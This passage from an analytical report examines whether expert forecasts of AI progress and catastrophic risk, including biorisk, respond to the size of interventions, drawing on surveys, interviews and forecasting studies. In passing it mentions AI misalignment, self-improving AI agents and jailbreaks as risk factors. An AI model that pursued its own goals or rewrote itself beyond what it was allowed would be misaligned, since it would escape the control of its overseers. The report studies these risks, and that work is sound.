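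AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be due to chance, since only 149 and 162 people answered the two questions, or to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge probability by how well an event fits a familiar picture. Chance became a weaker explanation in 2023, when 1,321 and 661 people answered and the medians were again 5 and 10 per cent. The means were 16.2 and 19.4 per cent, and given the published standard deviations, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The means show the size of the gap better than the medians do, because many people answer in round numbers and a small shift can move a median from 5 to 10.

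This resembles Tetlock's flood puzzle. Losing control of AI is a specific story, which is easier to picture than a broad category like "future AI advances". Some respondents may also have read the narrower question as asking what would happen *if* humans were unable to control AI. Either way, naming a vivid cause seems to have raised experts' answers to a question about their own field. That makes it more plausible that they also judge interventions by the picture a question evokes, though it doesn't test whether their answers respond to an intervention's size.

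The surveys' best-known inconsistency is between two sets of forecast dates. One group forecast when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group forecast the same for every *occupation*. The two milestones sound nearly identical, since an occupation consists largely of tasks.

| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
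|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before giving their dates, the group asked about occupations considered when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

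The question format also affected the forecasts. In 2023, people asked when the chance of AI doing all tasks would reach 50 per cent said in 17 years, on average. The equivalent figure was 34 years among people asked to give probabilities for fixed years.

These effects are far larger than those most interventions would produce. Even the severe compute cap from the start of the report delays its project by only ten and a half years. A survey that changed the wording along with the severity of the cap could easily hide a strong response to severity, or show one among people who ignore it.

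### What the existing data can still show

The survey questions do vary one quantity, the time period. Respondents had to assume that machines can already do every task, and then give the probability of two developments within two years and within thirty. The median probability that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians in both 2022 and 2023 were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty.

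At a constant hazard rate, a 20 per cent chance of a development within two years implies a 96 per cent chance within thirty, and a 10 per cent chance implies 79 per cent. The researchers' answers rose less than that, but anyone who thinks the development may never happen should give a lower figure for thirty years. Researchers therefore responded clearly to the length of the period, and perhaps as much as they should have. This was an easy test, though, because each person saw both periods in the same question.

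A harder test came in 2023, when a third group answered the broad extinction question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The median was 5 per cent with or without the limit, while the mean was 14.4 per cent with it and 16.2 per cent without. A difference that small could well be due to chance. Similar answers could also be correct, since researchers who expect AI to do every task by the middle of the century may expect nearly all of the danger to fall within 100 years, so a ten-year limit would have been a better test.

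AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can examine the responses to the questions about inputs. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the surveys' forecasts of dates in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that the code was open for others to use. A similar analysis of the input questions could calculate each person's elasticity and report how widely the elasticities vary, with and without the answers of 0 and 100 per cent.

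An analyst could also count how many people answered exactly 50 per cent when the question halved something. A large number would suggest that they were repeating the figure in the question instead of estimating the effect of the cut. Even that would not prove insensitivity to size, because someone who repeats the figure might answer 75 per cent for a cut of three quarters. If enough people answered several of the input questions, an analyst could check whether each person gave the same answer for every input. Testing how people respond to the size of a cut would require new data, with at least two sizes of cut to the same input.

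### Interviews about 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about a future surplus of researchers, rather than the past shortage that the surveys asked about. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replace each worker, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, while compute keeps growing at its recent rate. This would multiply research labour by 900.

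The interviewers then asked how long AI would take, in this scenario, to make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 and 30 years. Not everyone answered for those periods.

| Researcher | Normal progress | Time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 times |
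| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

The three researchers who answered for more than one amount of progress each gave different times for different amounts. The speed-up grows with the amount of progress for Researchers 1 and 5, but shrinks from 10 times to about 3 for Researcher 4. Interviewees gave arguments for both patterns. One expected diminishing returns after the easy improvements, unless compute grew as well. Another expected a new paradigm within three to ten years, comparable to the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and thought abundant labour would bring it much sooner.

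Researcher 5's lower figure of one year for ten years of progress is hard to defend. If the first three years of progress take one year, the last seven take no time at all. With the upper figure of two years, the last seven take one year, which is fast but possible. The interviewees stressed how uncertain they were, and an offhand range in a conversation is weak evidence of a fixed belief.

The interviews varied the amount of progress but kept the intervention at 900 times the labour, so nobody estimated the effect of 90 times. The sample was also tiny and came from the interviewers' own professional networks. The answers are still useful for comparison with the surveys. Forethought summarises the speed-up as between 2 and 20 times, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.10 to 0.44 for labour. The 2022 survey's figure of 0.42 would give a speed-up of about 17 times, near the top of that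 range. The two groups may therefore have broadly compatible views, although using a power law to extrapolate from half the researchers to 900 times as many is a big stretch.

### Slow corporations

Comparing a person's forecasts for a shortage and a surplus can also reveal inconsistencies in their beliefs. Under a power law, someone who expects three quarters of the progress from half the researchers should expect a third more progress from twice as many. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), apply this idea to much larger changes. They imagine three AI companies with the same total compute (10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year) but very different workforces.

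| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | No one above today's median | As at a leading company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best humans and think 50 times as fast. Many people doubt that this would speed up progress much, because they expect limited compute to hold it back. Greenblatt and Lifland ask them to consider SlowCorp first, where staff have a week to use the compute that NormalCorp's staff use in a year. If SlowCorp would make far less progress than NormalCorp, having far more time and staff ought to help a great deal. If it would do nearly as well, the same reasoning suggests that automation would add little.

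They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of SlowCorp's time to make the same total progress. They conclude that AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. SlowCorp has a 250th of NormalCorp's working hours, so a tenfold slowdown corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.42, ignoring the difference in quality, which happens to match the survey's figure for researchers.

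The steps up and down need not be symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland increase staff 50-fold but decrease it only fivefold, because extra staff get in each other's way. They also concede that a week is awkwardly short for starting a project, and that losing the few best researchers may hurt more than gaining many would help.

The most serious objection is that companies have adapted to their present mix of labour and compute. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of the water produces much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the water produces hardly any more, because it has run out of land. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, an expert can believe without contradiction that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp and that AutomatedCorp would be no faster.

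Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's mix is so special, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and both inputs still seem to matter. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans. The aliens could use the same argument about bottlenecks to predict, wrongly, that working at human speed would barely help. A defender of the argument can reply that progress depends on the number of experiments near the frontier, which has grown far less than compute because each experiment now needs more compute. As with Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the answer depends on which quantity is scarce.

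Greenblatt and Lifland present the exercise as an argument and did not collect answers from other experts. It could help in interviews, because an expert who gives very different answers for the two steps has to name the bottleneck that explains the difference. But the exercise has only one step in each direction, so an expert who expects a tenfold slowdown at SlowCorp and a tenfold speed-up at AutomatedCorp passes the check, even if they would answer "ten times" for any very large change in labour.

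## Risk forecasts at several levels of AI capability

The surveys of AI researchers asked about only one size of cut to each input. Forecasters of biological risk have estimated the risk at several levels of one AI capability, measured as the share of untrained people who can do difficult laboratory work with help from AI. No other published forecasts about AI come as close to a scope test.

### Three imagined results of a laboratory trial

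*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside a randomised trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, had recruited novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

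The 77 forecasters estimated the probability that in 2028 a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. They also estimated the probability of such an outbreak if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026 with newer models and got each of several possible results. In one of these results, 25 per cent of novices succeeded at the core tasks with AI and still only 5 per cent without it.

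| Novices who succeed with AI | Median outbreak risk | Elasticity from the level above | Added risk per extra point of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | | |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.53 | 0.020 points |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.024 points |

The forecasters look rather insensitive when judged by elasticity, especially in the first step, where success rises fivefold and the risk only a little more than doubles. Parry and colleagues summarise the result the same way. But an elasticity of one would be the right benchmark only if novices with AI were the sole source of risk, and some outbreaks would start with laboratory accidents or trained scientists, however little AI helps beginners.

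Suppose those other sources account for 0.2 points of the risk at every level. Novices with AI then account for 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1 points. This part of the risk rises fivefold when their success rises fivefold, and 2.2-fold when their success doubles. The forecasters did not state the figure of 0.2. It is the value that makes the first increase exactly proportional, so only the second increase tests the assumption, and it is almost proportional too. Under this assumption, the elasticity rises from 0.53 to 0.89 because the constant part of the risk becomes a smaller share of the total.

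The last column of the table does not depend on any assumption about other sources. Each extra percentage point of success adds about the same amount of risk in both steps, and the small difference could come from rounding. Because the medians are rounded to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3 per cent, the true slope could be as high as 0.025 in the first step and as low as 0.020 in the second.

A steady slope shows that the forecasters used the number, but they may still have given it too little weight. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) offers a model to compare their forecasts with. It multiplies the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by the chance that such a person tries to in a given year, and by the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic. In the main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates with the necessary laboratory skill from 1 to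 11 per cent and helps people plan an attack. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the yearly risk grows only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. On Righetti's central estimates, about three quarters of the baseline risk comes from people with doctorates in laboratory biology, who are few but much more likely to try than the graduates whom AI adds in large numbers.

In that scenario, each point of success adds 0.09 points of risk, more than four times the slope in the survey. Eleven reviewers made their own estimates with the model, and their median rise was from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, or 0.05 points of risk per point of success. Both figures make the forecasters' 0.02 look much too low, but besides raising the graduates' skill, Righetti's scenario doubles the specialists' success rate, raises everyone else's tenfold, and assumes that more people without doctorates in the field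 will try. If only the graduates' skill changes, the same multiplication gives a rise from about 0.16 to 0.47 per cent, or 0.03 points of risk per point of success.

The remaining gap between 0.02 and 0.03 means little. Righetti counts any epidemic that kills 10,000 people, a lower threshold than the survey's, and the 90 per cent range for the risk in the main scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. The forecasters' slope is therefore consistent with at least one explicit model, though the model is too uncertain to show that the slope is right.

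The same people answered for every result, so this was also an internal test, which is easier to pass than an external one. The medians may hide how individuals responded. If some forecasters raised their answers sharply at 25 per cent and others only at 50, the medians could still rise in a straight line. Individual views did differ widely, with the middle half of the baseline forecasts running from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

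A trial result is also an observation rather than an intervention. If half of all novices succeeded with AI, the models of 2026 would probably be much better at many other things too, and some of the added risk may reflect those other abilities. The forecasters also thought the higher levels were unlikely. After learning the first trial's result, their median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat.

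### The real trial and the revisions that followed

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial's results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 novices worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Five of the 76 without AI completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
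|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the overall forecast for the AI group had been right, about 21 of its 77 members would have succeeded. The superforecasters came closest, but even they expected AI to double the success rate. The differences between the forecaster groups are uncertain because the groups were small.

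The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helped. The data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it 2.6-fold. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial does rule out a success rate anywhere near 27 per cent for novices using mid-2025 models.

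Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and estimated the outbreak risk again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

The forecasters had expected 27 per cent success, and when they learned it was 5 per cent, they lowered their risk forecasts by only a third. In the hypothetical 2026 trials, the median risk forecast falls by more than half when success drops from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. The forecasters had some reason to move less after the actual trial, because it tested 2025 models and the outbreak question was about 2028. It is therefore hard to say whether they lowered their forecasts enough.

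The 0.3 per cent risk they gave before the trial is more puzzling. Anyone who expected 27 per cent success from the models of 2025 had reason to expect at least as much from those of 2026, and in the forecasters' answers about imagined trials, that success rate goes with a risk of 0.7 per cent or more. Their baseline instead matches their answer for 5 per cent success. Either their views about what a given success rate implies changed between the two surveys, or the median forecasts for the different questions came from different people, or many forecasters had not connected their view of the trial with their view of the risk. Each forecaster's answers would show which explanation is right.

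A comparison between more and less accurate forecasters also suggests only a weak connection between how surprising the result was and how people revised their forecasts. Parry and colleagues report that, of the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, six lowered their risk forecast, eight left it unchanged and one raised it. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 20, 22 and eight among the other 50. In both groups, 40 per cent lowered their forecast, although the less accurate group should have been more surprised by the result. One would expect this if people responded to AI helping less than they thought without considering how much less. But 15 people is a small sample, and the counts don't show how far each person moved. The ranking also covered 12 questions, so some people outside the top 15 may have been right about the core tasks.

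The revisions also reflect more than the trial result, because participants in the second survey saw one another's forecasts. Their answers moved into a noticeably narrower range. Some of those who lowered their risk forecasts may have been moving towards the group, as may the nine who raised theirs after a disappointing result for AI. Measuring the response to the trial alone would require collecting new forecasts before showing participants what the others thought.

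### Different capabilities, similar answers

An earlier study from the institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), covered more kinds of capability. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent. They then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some new capability by early 2026. In one of them, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert raised the estimate to 1.5 per cent for that scenario, and by a similar amount for several others. The generalists gave similar answers.

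These experts may not be typical. The forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* notes that only 3 per cent of the roughly 1,500 experts the institute invited took part, perhaps because it told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People already worried about AI and epidemics were probably more willing to spend that long. This could have raised both the 0.3 and the 1.5 per cent forecasts, and it makes the ratio between them uncertain.

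Giving 1.5 per cent for several different capabilities does not by itself show scope insensitivity, because the capabilities have no common scale. Nobody can say, for example, that a virology test is three times as large as a plan-writing exercise. Experts may also treat each capability as a sign of the same underlying change. An AI model that matches top virologists on one test can probably do many other things that matter for the risk, and a model that passes a different hard test can probably do most of the same things. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts make this inference explicitly. They consider what broader capabilities a model would have if it could solve every task up to a given difficulty, and base their estimates on those capabilities. Experts who follow this procedure should give the same estimate for two tests that imply the same broader capabilities.

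The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to produce influenza virus, slightly less than the 1.5 per cent if AI matched virologists on the test. The difference may be due to chance, but even equal answers would be strange, because a high test score is only a sign that AI might help people in the laboratory, while the other scenario states that it already has helped half of them. A model that could help half of all novices produce the virus would presumably also help trained scientists, who are more dangerous, so the risk from trained scientists is not a good reason to rate the test scenario as equally or more risky.

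The two capabilities have since proved to be separate. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists' score on the test by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. In the trial that summer, 5 per cent of novices with the leading models completed the core tasks. Experts who took the test score as a sign that AI could soon teach laboratory work to beginners were reading too much into it.

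The later survey also casts doubt on how firmly experts held the 1.5 per cent forecast. Its participants gave their first forecasts after o3 had passed the threshold, yet their median risk for 2028 was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier baseline. The two panels differed, and some members of the second may not have known about o3. Still, if passing the test really multiplied the risk by five, the later forecasts should have shown some of that increase. The experts who gave 1.5 per cent may have been reacting to the idea of a breakthrough, and that reaction may have faded when the breakthrough turned out to be one more test result. That would fit Kahneman's account of judgment by a typical image. It would also fit the attenuation model, if experts had a default answer for "AI becomes dangerous in biology" and were unsure how far to move from it in each scenario.

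### Safeguards at two levels

The experts forecast the risk at two levels of AI capability, assuming that AI had enabled either 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to produce the virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, states the median forecast for the 50 per cent level but plots the median for the 10 per cent level without printing the number.

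The forecast risk rises from 0.3 per cent at baseline to 1.25 per cent when half of non-experts succeed. This is an increase of 0.019 percentage points for each percentage point of success, almost the same slope as in the later survey. At this constant rate, the risk would be about 0.5 per cent when 10 per cent of non-experts succeed. A median forecast close to 1.25 per cent at that level would mean that the experts had responded to the idea of AI helping non-experts and had largely ignored how many it helped. The calculation assumes that almost no non-experts succeed at baseline, which is reasonable because most experts expected the capabilities in the study to arrive only between 2030 and 2040.

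To check the model's main scenario, in which an extra 10 per cent of graduates gain the skill, Righetti compared it with the closest survey question and read off a rise in risk from 0.3 to about 2 per cent. The 2 per cent is probably not the experts' median for the 10 per cent level, because they would then expect more risk when a tenth of non-experts succeed than when half do. It more likely comes from a different group of participants or from a scenario with further assumptions, so comparing it with the 1.25 per cent forecast for when half succeed would not be a valid test of scope sensitivity.

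The experts also forecast the risk at both levels with safeguards in place. One safeguard would require the most advanced AI models to stay closed, so that nobody outside the company could download them, and to have protections against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The other would legally require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards, the median forecast at the 50 per cent level fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, and the risk returned close to the baseline at both levels.

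The experts seem to give the same answer whether AI has helped a tenth or half of novices, but this is not necessarily a sign of insensitivity, because a strong safeguard would produce the same pattern among people who respond fully to size. At the 50 per cent level, the safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89 per cent. If the answer at the 10 per cent level were proportional, removing the same share would lower the risk there from 0.49 to 0.32 per cent. Both 0.32 and 0.4 per cent are close to the baseline, and a panel of 46 people who disagree widely could not reliably tell them apart.

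A weaker safeguard would make a better test. If it removed half of the added risk, a proportional response would leave about 0.4 per cent at the lower level and 0.8 per cent at the higher one. Experts who assume that safeguards bring the risk back to normal would give the same answer at both levels.

Using 0.3 per cent as the standard for "normal" is also a problem, because order screening would stop some people who don't use AI and so should reduce the baseline as well. If it reduced the baseline to 0.2 per cent, then a total of 0.4 per cent would mean that AI still doubled the risk after the safeguards were in place. To measure how much of AI's contribution the safeguards remove, the experts would also have to forecast the risk with safeguards and without the new capability.

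### Threefold and tenfold faster progress

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study that METR ran with the institute, reports forecasts of the pace of AI progress from eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. "Threefold acceleration" meant that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability for this was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

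Two of the pilot's conditions form a rough scale, with AI beating humans at research tasks that take a day in one and at projects that take a month in the other. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought success on the day-long tasks uninformative. Assuming success on the month-long projects raised the superforecasters' median probability of the acceleration from 8 to 18 per cent but left the experts' almost unchanged, at 20.5. Yet the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Their forecasts seem to rise sharply past some threshold of capability, which the month-long projects don't reach. However, one participant noted that the month-long projects differ from the day-long tasks in more than length, because they also demand more novelty and open-ended planning.

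The pilot did include two sizes of the same change in its questions about effects on society. Participants estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid, first with no condition, then assuming a threefold acceleration and a tenfold one. For every event, the experts' median forecast with no condition was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent.

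METR shows the conditional medians in a chart and describes them in words. Both groups gave significantly higher risks if progress accelerated, with similar relative increases, and the gap between the groups persisted even at tenfold acceleration. These findings show that the forecasts responded to acceleration, but not how much higher the risk was at tenfold than at threefold, which a scope test needs to compare.

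Conditional forecasts must average to the baseline, which partly explains the persistent gap. A superforecaster who gives the threefold acceleration an 8 per cent chance and an extreme event less than 0.5 per cent cannot coherently put the event above about 6 per cent if the acceleration happens. The experts already put it above 18 per cent without assuming the acceleration. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly, but it shows why assuming the acceleration could hardly have brought the two groups' forecasts together.

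Even the full set of medians would be difficult to interpret. The definition of a threefold acceleration covers anything *at least* that fast, so a participant could have had a tenfold acceleration in mind when answering the threefold question. The experts' written reasons also show that they generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected massive changes in energy use to follow. For someone who thinks this way, a tenfold acceleration adds little, so similar answers for the two conditions would reflect saturation. The superforecasters disagreed about whether a threefold acceleration implied general intelligence, so similar answers from them would need a different explanation.

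The small sample limits what these medians can show. With eight experts, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers. If those are 5 and 40 per cent, the median is 22.5 per cent, which may be nobody's view. The eight were not a random sample of AI forecasters. Even if they had been, a range would have to run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest to have a 93 per cent chance of containing the wider group's median. On several questions, the answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

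Eight experts are still enough to show the direction of a response, because everyone answered for both accelerations. If all eight gave a higher risk for tenfold than for threefold acceleration, chance would be a poor explanation, since eight people equally likely to move either way would all move up only once in 256 times. The chance of at least seven moving up would be 3.5 per cent. Estimating an elasticity, or finding out whether experts respond more strongly than superforecasters, would take far more people.

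## Risk forecasts with a policy or safeguard present or absent

Most forecasts of how policy would change AI risk compare a world with a measure to a world without it, leaving forecasters to decide how strong the measure is. The biological-risk study asked about two levels of AI capability and named its safeguards.

### Twenty-four risks under "pragmatic mitigations"

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk, from biased decisions to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk varied from 34 to 163.

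To forecast the harm from each risk over the next five years, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are and add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

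Average severity was lower under pragmatic mitigations for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe also fell:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
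| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The drop in severity looks uniform partly because of the scale, on which each level represents roughly a hundred times the dollar loss of the level below. A fall of 0.36 points therefore divides the typical loss by about five, and a fall of 0.53 points divides it by more than eleven. The *expected* loss falls much less, because nearly all of it comes from catastrophes, which become only about half as likely for the risks in the table. These conversions are rough because money was one of ten kinds of harm on the scale.

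Still, the risks differ so much that one would expect some to fall much more than others. Saeri and colleagues point out that a safeguard built into a general-purpose AI model can reduce several risks at once, since the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. That would explain why those three risks fell by similar amounts, but not why environmental harm, which comes largely from the energy and materials data centres use, also fell by at least 0.36 points.

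The experts may instead have applied to every risk a general sense that mitigations help somewhat. The attenuation model predicts this for people who are unsure how much a vague policy would achieve. The Delphi process may also have made the answers more alike, because experts saw charts of each other's ratings between rounds.

Alternatively, the experts may have responded strongly to the policies they imagined, but imagined very different ones. Their written comments support this. One expert imagined reducing discrimination through bias audits, more diverse training data and human oversight. Another expected much of the benefit for misalignment to come from slower AI progress and rules that force companies to improve their internal security. A third, writing about false information, could not think of any affordable measure that would be enough. Averaging forecasts based on dozens of different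 sets of policies, some weak and some drastic, could give much the same result for every risk.

Saeri and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the differences that did appear. The forecast chance of catastrophe fell by more percentage points for risks that started high. They suggest that experts may find these risks easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that a high number has more room to fall. They write, "Our design cannot distinguish these mechanisms." The third explanation could hold even if the measures worked equally well on every risk. If they removed 45 per cent of each risk, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would fall by nine points and a 10 per cent chance by four and a half.

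The researchers deliberately kept the descriptions of the mitigations short because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor experts on something even specialists could not translate into real policies. They acknowledge that this left experts free to imagine different policies, although six people who tested the survey all took the wording to mean realistic, near-term measures. The concern about anchoring is reasonable, but without a number, nobody can tell whether the experts would expect twice the effort to remove more of the risk.

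The study also lacked a baseline forecast, since both scenarios were hypothetical. An expert who already expects governments to take pragmatic measures would give a baseline close to the second scenario, so the difference between the two scenarios would overstate what those measures add to the expected future. The study also had no scenario in which the mitigations did nothing. *ForecastBench-Sim* used this kind of control with an AI model. It replaced a real change of government in the simulation with an empty condition, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its baseline. A similar control for the experts could have shown how much of the drop in forecast risk came from merely mentioning mitigations.

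A policy forecast can specify how large an effect the policy would have. In the interview *AI Probability Trees*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave a 25 per cent chance that policy would slow artificial general intelligence by ten years, and estimated that a ten-year delay would reduce the "badness" by 30 per cent. If each year of delay removes the same share of the remaining harm, a five-year delay would remove 16 per cent and a twenty-year delay 51 per cent. If the forecaster also gave estimates for five and twenty years, an analyst could check whether she expects the benefit to grow steadily with longer delays, grow more slowly, or stay the same for any long delay.

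### A workshop on policies and warning events

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which had recently called for a six-month pause in the development of leading AI models. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts tried to compare specific policies, with five or six of them answering a typical question. Aldred (2023) reports the median answers in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*.

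One group of questions concerned AI agents that improve themselves by rewriting the software around their underlying language model. One policy would stop models from calling themselves through their API, the interface programs use to reach a model. The other, an export control, would ban anyone in the United States from openly releasing the most powerful language models.

| Condition | Chance of self-improvement |
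|---|---|
| No API restrictions | 90% |
| API restrictions | 67% |
| At most one of the two policies | 90% |
| Both policies | 60% |

Participants' forecasts imply that API restrictions alone lower the chance of self-improvement only slightly, from 90 to about 85 per cent, and that adding export controls lowers it by about 25 points more. Participants put the chance at 67 per cent with API restrictions and 60 per cent with both policies. This seven-point difference understates the effect of adding export controls, because the 67 per cent covers every future with API restrictions, including those that also have export controls. Participants gave API restrictions a 7 per cent chance by 2027 and both policies together a 5 per cent chance, so five of every seven futures with API restrictions also have export controls. If the chance of self-improvement is 60 per cent in those five and averages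 67 per cent over all seven, it must be about 85 per cent in the other two.

The 85 per cent figure depends on medians from a handful of people, possibly different people for each question, and would change a lot if the 7 or the 5 were rounded differently. The example still shows how a forecast that assumes one policy can include the effect of another policy that tends to come with it.

The participants also thought it more likely that over ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030 with limits on compute (68 per cent) than without them (51 per cent), partly because the leaders could not race ahead. Aldred gives no figure for the limit, but the number of developers that catch up must depend on it, since a very loose limit would hold nobody back and a tight one could bring many smaller companies level with the leaders.

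Participants also forecast whether a warning event would lead to new policies. They put the chance of US compute restrictions by 2025 at 10 per cent without a prior "moderate AI catastrophe" and 30 per cent with one, because they expected a disaster to win support for measures that seemed politically impossible. A moderate catastrophe was any disaster that led a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Both a damaging fraud and an accident that killed thousands could meet this definition, although they would probably lead to very different laws.

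### Learning of a policy and imposing it

If catastrophes make compute restrictions more likely, then restrictions are evidence that one has happened. Suppose a moderate catastrophe before 2025 had a 20 per cent chance. The workshop's figures would then imply a 6 per cent chance of both a catastrophe and restrictions, and an 8 per cent chance of restrictions without a catastrophe. Someone who learned only that the United States had restricted compute should have raised their probability of a catastrophe from 20 to 43 per cent.

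This is the barometer problem applied to policy: *learning* that a government has adopted a measure also reveals something about the world that led to it, whereas *imposing* the measure does not. The two kinds of forecast use the same risks in each state of the world but weight them differently:

risk on learning of a policy = sum over states of P(state, given the policy) × risk in that state with the policy

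risk on imposing a policy = sum over states of P(state) × risk in that state with the policy

A made-up example shows how this can hide the effect of a policy's strength. Suppose 17 of 100 equally likely futures are dangerous. Without a cap on compute, the risk of a disaster is 50 per cent in a dangerous future and 10 per cent in any other. A mild cap cuts the risk by a quarter and a strict cap cuts it by half. Governments are more likely to adopt caps, especially strict ones, when they can see danger.

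| | No cap | Mild cap | Strict cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous futures with this policy | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Other futures with this policy | 70 | 9 | 4 |
| Risk in a dangerous future | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Risk in any other future | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Risk on learning of the policy | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Risk on imposing the policy | 16.8% | 12.6% | 8.4% |

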